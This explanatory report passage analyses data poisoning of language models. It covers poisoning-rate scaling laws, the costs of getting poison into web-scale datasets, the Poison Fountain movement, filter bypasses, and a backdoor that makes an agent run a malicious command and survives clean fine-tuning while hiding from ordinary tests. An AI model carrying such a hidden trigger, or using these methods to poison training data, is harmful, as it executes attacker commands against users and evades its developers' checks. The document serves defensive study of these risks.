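- It cuts off part of the honest data, which lowers the average by 1/K when q = 2.
- It still lets each poisoned example have a value as extreme as K, so the poison can shift the average by about ηK.

A higher cap reduces the first error and increases the second. With η = 1%, both errors equal 0.1 at K = 10. With η = 0.01%, both equal 0.01 at K = 100. Reducing the poison by a factor of 100 therefore makes these errors 10 times smaller. Since the loss depends on the square of the error, the damage is 100 times smaller, and the exponent is 1 instead of 2.

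For other values of q, the best cap is proportional to η^(−1/q) and the damage to η^(2 − 2/q). The damage exponent is 1.5 for q = 4 and approaches 2 as q increases. With light-tailed data, extreme values are rare enough that the learner can set a low cap without losing much honest information, so the damage is again roughly proportional to the square of the poisoning rate.

### Two exponents in the solvable model

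To prove a result of this kind for a complete learning problem, Halder and colleagues studied a linear regression with P unknown weights and D training examples. Each example provides information about only one weight, and the sizes of the clean examples are heavy-tailed. The learner caps extreme values at the K that minimises the damage. The resulting exponent depends on the amount of data per weight.

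If D is much larger than P, every weight has many clean and many poisoned examples. The poison shifts each weight by about ηK, as in the calculation of the average, and the exponent is again 2 − 2/q.

If the ratio of P to D stays fixed while η shrinks, each weight has only a few examples. A share of the weights proportional to η has a poisoned example and too little clean data to outweigh it, so each of these weights moves by an amount proportional to the cap, K. The average squared error from poison is then proportional to ηK², compared with η²K² when data are plentiful. The damage from capping honest values is proportional to K^(−q). The best cap balances the two, which makes the error proportional to η^(q/(q + 2)).

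For q = 2, the exponents are 1 with plentiful data and 1/2 with scarce data, so reducing the poison by a factor of 100 would reduce the damage by a factor of 100 with plentiful data but only 10 with scarce data. The exponent is smaller with scarce data whenever q is above about 1.24. Halder and colleagues proved both formulas for this model, and simulations matched them.

### From the solvable model to language models

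Halder and colleagues argue that limited training time may have a similar effect in language models, whose training data is not capped in this way. Changing a model's parameters in some directions alters the loss sharply, and training settles those directions quickly but makes much slower progress in flatter ones. Stopping after a time T leaves directions with a curvature below about 1/T largely unlearned, so the stopping time acts as a cap on the inverse of the curvature.

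More training reduces the clean error that remains, in proportion to T^(−β), but also lets the influence of the poison grow in proportion to T^γ. If the inverse curvatures are heavy-tailed, both relationships are power laws. At the training time where the two effects balance, the exponent is

a = 2β/(β + γ).

This part of the account is still a hypothesis. It treats the loss late in training as a quadratic function. It also assumes that the inverse curvatures are heavy-tailed, but the numerical evidence for this comes from one model with 168 million parameters, trained on up to 3 billion tokens. Finally, it assumes that the actual training time is close to the time at which the two effects balance. The balancing time depends on η, but a developer who does not know about the poison cannot take η into account when deciding how long to train.

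The theory may explain why the measured exponents changed during training. The exponent began near 1 in both the smaller and the larger models. It fell in the smaller models, which Halder and colleagues attribute to a mismatch between the training and test data that keeps the term proportional to η large. It rose in the larger models, as expected if the mismatch is small and training is approaching the balance point.

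The law may not hold at poisoning rates as low as those in the backdoor experiments, since the solvable model has a different exponent when η is very small compared with the ratio of parameters to data. For a rough estimate, suppose that it does hold with an exponent of 1, and that 1% poison raises the clean perplexity by 10%. Then 0.00016% poison would raise it by 0.0016%, for example from 20 to 20.0003. A developer would be very unlikely to notice this change, but that much poison was enough to give a model with 13 billion parameters a working backdoor.

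## Poison from the open web and what later clean training removes

To poison a language model through its pretraining data, an outsider has to get text past the developer's crawlers and filters, and the effect must then survive later training on data the developer chose. In the experiments with 250 poisoned documents, the researchers added the documents to the training set themselves. They found that further pretraining on clean text weakened a backdoor only slowly.

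### Buying part of a dataset

Many large image datasets contain only web addresses and captions, because storing the images would cost too much or raise copyright problems. Users download the images from the original sites. If a site's domain name has expired, someone else can buy it and supply different images from the same addresses.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found that $60 would have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images in either the LAION-400M or the COYO-700M dataset. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images. The buyer would not control the captions, but an attack could work without changing them. The researchers replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the dataset) in a private copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on the result. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time.

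Carlini and colleagues searched two datasets for signs that anyone had done this and found none. After the researchers warned them, the maintainers of six datasets added a cryptographic hash for each image, a fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all. Download software can then discard any image that does not match its hash, but it also discards images that a site has only resized. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those still matched the originals.

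Volunteers usually remove vandalism from Wikipedia quickly, but developers train on periodic snapshots, which keep whatever was on each page when Wikipedia took them. Carlini and colleagues, who made no edits themselves, estimated that well-timed edits could have reached 6.5% of English articles, though they expected bans and limits on editing to keep a real attacker well below that. They proposed holding each snapshot back while editors corrected it. They estimated that editors would catch 90% of bad edits if given one day, compared with 50% if given five minutes.

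Neither remedy works for the web as a whole. Most pretraining text comes from general crawls such as Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages, and nobody has a trusted original of each page to compare with the stored copy.

### Poison Fountain and the movement to spoil training data

Poison Fountain, a project that drew public attention in January 2026, asks website owners to feed AI crawlers text and code containing deliberate errors. Futurism reported that month that the organisers consider machine intelligence a threat to humanity and say they want to damage it. An unnamed member told The Register that the people behind the project work for major US AI companies. The organisers promised a practically endless supply of poisoned data, but Futurism noted that nobody yet knew how many sites would take part or how easily AI companies could filter it out.

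Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, later collected 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities and found 3,312 that described some action against AI. Only 151 of these concerned data poisoning of this kind. Many more concerned tools that artists use to alter their images so that models trained on them learn the wrong thing. Poison Fountain's developer had written more than half of the posts in its community.

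Three annotators checked 322 samples of Poison Fountain's output and found at least one error in 68% of them, such as an invented fact, a misused programming function or broken logic. They found no errors in the other 32%, which were probably harmless as training data. A public pipeline for filtering code accepted 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code, because it checks a file's format and not whether the program works. That pipeline takes its files from public code repositories, so the result matters only if someone uploads the poisoned code to one.

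Zhang and colleagues also examined tarpits, which trap web crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. The text filters accepted only 16.4% of one tarpit's output, but a trivial change in punctuation raised this to 91.9%.

Little of this material had reached the public archive. In the six monthly crawls from January to June 2026, Common Crawl stored 14 documents from Poison Fountain and 550 from two tarpits, all from sites that the tools' developers ran. One tarpit page was also in FineWeb, a widely used pretraining dataset. Commercial crawlers may have collected more, but AI companies don't publish what their crawlers store.

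These figures describe the data, not its effect on a model. Even 250 documents from Poison Fountain would probably do much less than the 250 in the backdoor experiments, because those all taught the same response to the same trigger. Poison Fountain's errors are spread over many subjects, and the training data also includes plenty of correct text on most of them. The errors would probably lower the model's general quality slightly, by an amount that depends on the poison's share of the training text. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* suggests that specialised systems in hospitals and banks may be more exposed than the large chatbots, because they often learn from narrower datasets with fewer security checks.

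One success of the wider movement probably involved no training. In 2026, coordinated Reddit posts caused the AI summary on the search engine DuckDuckGo to state for a time that President Trump had died, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). A search summary draws on pages that the search engine finds when the user asks, so it can repeat a false post without any change to the model, and the operator can correct it without retraining the model.

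### Comments on other people's websites

Outsiders can also write on websites they don't own. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimates how often a comment planted on a web page would end up in a training set. The researchers posted nothing on real sites. They took pages that Common Crawl had already stored, replaced existing comments with their own, and processed the pages with the software that prepared the training data for Olmo 3, an open language model. The estimate has three parts:

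- About 3.4% of the pages had a comment section.
- On those pages, 71.9% of the planted comments remained after the software had extracted the main text.
- Of the pages that still contained a planted comment, 5.5% passed the filters for format, language and quality.

Multiplying these gives 0.13%, so an adversary who tried pages at random would need about 190,000 attempts to get 250 poisoned pages into the training set.

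The real number of attempts could be much higher, because only about 23% of pages with comment sections accepted comments from people without an account. If the adversary could use only those pages, the number would exceed 800,000, and moderators or spam filters might still remove the comments before a crawler arrived. The quality filters would add little protection. 7.2% of the pages passed with their original comments, and 5.5% passed with planted ones. The filters judge each page as a whole, and a short comment changes it only slightly.

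These figures also give a rough upper limit on how much of the training text an outsider could write through comments. Suppose the adversary comments once on every page with a comment section, all pages pass the filters at the same rate, and the average page has 750 words. Planted comments would then appear in 3.4% × 71.9%, or about 2.4%, of the documents in the final training set. The comments in the study averaged 37.5 words, or 5% of such a page, so they would make up about 0.12% of the text. Poisoning 0.1% of the text would therefore require commenting on most of the crawled pages that have comment sections, while poisoning 0.001% would require commenting on fewer than 1% of them.

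Online advertising, another possible way to put text on many sites at once, did not work. The researchers found more than a million advertising slots in stored pages but no text advertisements. Most advertisements load only when a browser opens the page, and Common Crawl stores the page before that happens. When the researchers opened 10,000 pages in a browser, most of the advertisements appeared in separate frames that text-extraction software cannot read.

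Some developers now have a language model rewrite web pages in clearer prose before training. This would remove some kinds of poison much better than others. Gibberish survived rewriting in only 1.2% of poisoned documents, and a backdoor's trigger survived in 6.7%. But a claim that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%, because a faithful rewrite keeps the meaning of a fluent sentence.

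### What instruction tuning leaves of a planted preference

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* also tests whether such claims influence a model. The researchers pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text mixed with poison that praised one of two rival companies. They tested three pairs of rivals, one each from the car, aircraft and vaccine industries. For each pair, they used 20 new questions and compared the probability the model gave to an answer favouring the adversary's choice with the probability it gave to the same answer with the names swapped. Clean models favoured the adversary's choice 52% to 55% of the time.

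The researchers then instruction-tuned each model by training it on poison-free examples of good answers to users' requests. The table shows the increase in preference for the adversary's choice, in percentage points, compared with a clean model of the same size at the same stage.

| Parameters | 0.001% poison, before tuning | 0.001% poison, after tuning | 0.1% poison, before tuning | 0.1% poison, after tuning | Share left at 0.1% |
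|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 1.8 | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 3.1 | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 4.2 | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 1.5 | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 2.3 | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

Poisoning at a rate of 0.1% shifted every model's preferences by about 20 points. After instruction tuning, 40% of this shift remained in the smallest model and less than 15% in the two largest.

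The pattern is weaker at 0.001%. The larger models again kept a smaller share of the shift, but partly because they had acquired a larger shift in pretraining. The remaining shift was between 1.5 and 4.2 points, with no steady trend by size. With only 20 questions for each pair of companies, differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

The larger models may have shifted more at 0.001% because they trained on more poison. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so at any given rate the largest model trained on 20 times as many poisoned tokens as the smallest. The 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% and the 65-million-parameter model at 0.01% trained on similar amounts of poison, about 280,000 and 260,000 tokens. Their preferences shifted by 11.1 and 9.5 points, despite the tenfold difference in the share of poison. The amount may therefore matter more than the share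 for a general preference, as it does for backdoors, though the comparison is imperfect because the models also differed in size.

The figures in the table are for poison written as a conversation with labelled speakers, which a filter could easily recognise. Poison without the labels worked almost as well before tuning, but after tuning its effect had practically disappeared in the two largest models.

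### A triggered rule that survives three stages of clean training

Hu and colleagues found much greater persistence for their backdoor that makes an agent run a malicious command. In their main experiments, they pretrained all three model sizes on the same 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then trained each model on clean data in three stages:

1. Supervised fine-tuning used about 140,000 examples of good answers, nearly half of them about computer commands.
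2. Preference training used about 9,400 pairs of answers to teach the model to favour the safer one.
3. Reinforcement learning rewarded the model for solving 200 command-line tasks that software could check automatically.

The researchers tested two types of trigger. A rare trigger is a string that almost never occurs in ordinary text, so the adversary has to place it where the agent will read it. An ordinary trigger is a kind of text that can appear naturally in a user's own request, so the adversary doesn't have to do anything after the poisoning. They ran the agent 32 times on each request that contained a trigger. The table gives averages over three training runs, measured after all three clean stages, with the lowest and highest run in brackets.

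| Parameters | Ordinary trigger: at least one success in 32 | Ordinary trigger: success per attempt | Rare trigger: at least one success in 32 | Rare trigger: success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 0.7% | 2.1% (0–3.6%) | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 10.9% | 4.0% (0.3–9.4%) | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 50.9% | 10.5% (3.8–20.0%) | 1.8% |

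Average success rose with model size for both triggers. For the ordinary trigger, every run of the largest model did better than every run of the smaller ones. The evidence is weaker for the rare trigger because the ranges overlap. In the single runs with 50,000 poisoned documents, success did not rise consistently with model size.

The clean training stages did not remove the backdoor. For the largest model and the ordinary trigger, the share of requests with at least one success was 30.2% after pretraining, 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The rise during supervised fine-tuning probably came from the model learning the chat format. Reinforcement learning weakened the rare trigger somewhat, from 13.8% to 10.5%.

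These results are for poisoned documents that stated the rule as fact in ordinary prose. Hu and colleagues also tried documents that imitated conversations in which an assistant followed the rule. With these documents, the largest model's final success rates were only 3.2% for the ordinary trigger and zero for the rare one. The researchers suggest that later training on clean conversations can replace a pattern of response but does not contradict a stated fact. They did not test this explanation separately.

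Less poison had a much weaker effect. In one run of the largest model with a rare trigger, 2,500 poisoned documents (0.0005% of the text) led to at least one success on 1.4% of requests. A run with 50,000 documents led to only 0.8%, so chance probably accounts for much of the difference.

Tests without the trigger didn't reveal the backdoor. After the three stages, the poisoned models never produced the malicious command on a standard set of 300 command-line requests. When the researchers removed the trigger from their own test requests, the command appeared in at most 0.06% of attempts. The largest poisoned models began their answers with the correct command 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for a clean model. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, which can stop a harmful command even if nobody knows what triggered it.

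### Why model size seems to have opposite effects

Larger models kept less of a planted preference but were more likely to follow a planted rule. This may be because instruction tuning consists largely of ordinary questions with honest answers, which counteract a general preference but not a rule that depends on a trigger. Larger models may be better at learning both the general way of answering from the clean examples and the exception from the poison.

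The form of the poison doesn't explain the difference. Ordinary prose was the most durable form in Hu and colleagues' experiments, but in the experiments with company preferences, poison without speaker labels had the smallest remaining effect in the largest models.

The measurements also differ. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* compares a model's preference before and after tuning, so one can calculate how much of it remained. The same calculation makes no sense for Hu and colleagues' largest model, which would have kept about 307% of its backdoor. Their success rate depends on both how well the model retains the rule and how well it can issue commands, and larger models may be better at both. Counting a backdoor as successful if it works at least once in 32 attempts also makes weak backdoors look strong. If an agent has a 5% chance of running the command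 on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it will meet that standard about 81% of the time. But the success rate per attempt also rose steeply with model size, so the counting method can't fully explain the larger models' higher scores.

Later training may even have helped the backdoor. Hu and colleagues' models practised giving computer commands, the ability the backdoor needs, whereas the models with planted preferences received only chat and safety examples. Training on commands would probably have affected a preference between two car makers differently, since that preference does not depend on any new skill.

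Finally, the two sets of models overlapped in size only between 0.6 and 1.3 billion parameters, and their exposure to poison differed. Hu and colleagues trained all three sizes on the same text. In the other experiments, larger models were trained on more poison but kept less of its effect at the 0.1% rate. To find out whether the trigger accounts for the difference, researchers could plant a preference and a triggered rule in the same models, then give them the same clean training. They would also need to measure both behaviours straight after pretraining, in a format the models could already handle, to tell how much the clean training had removed.
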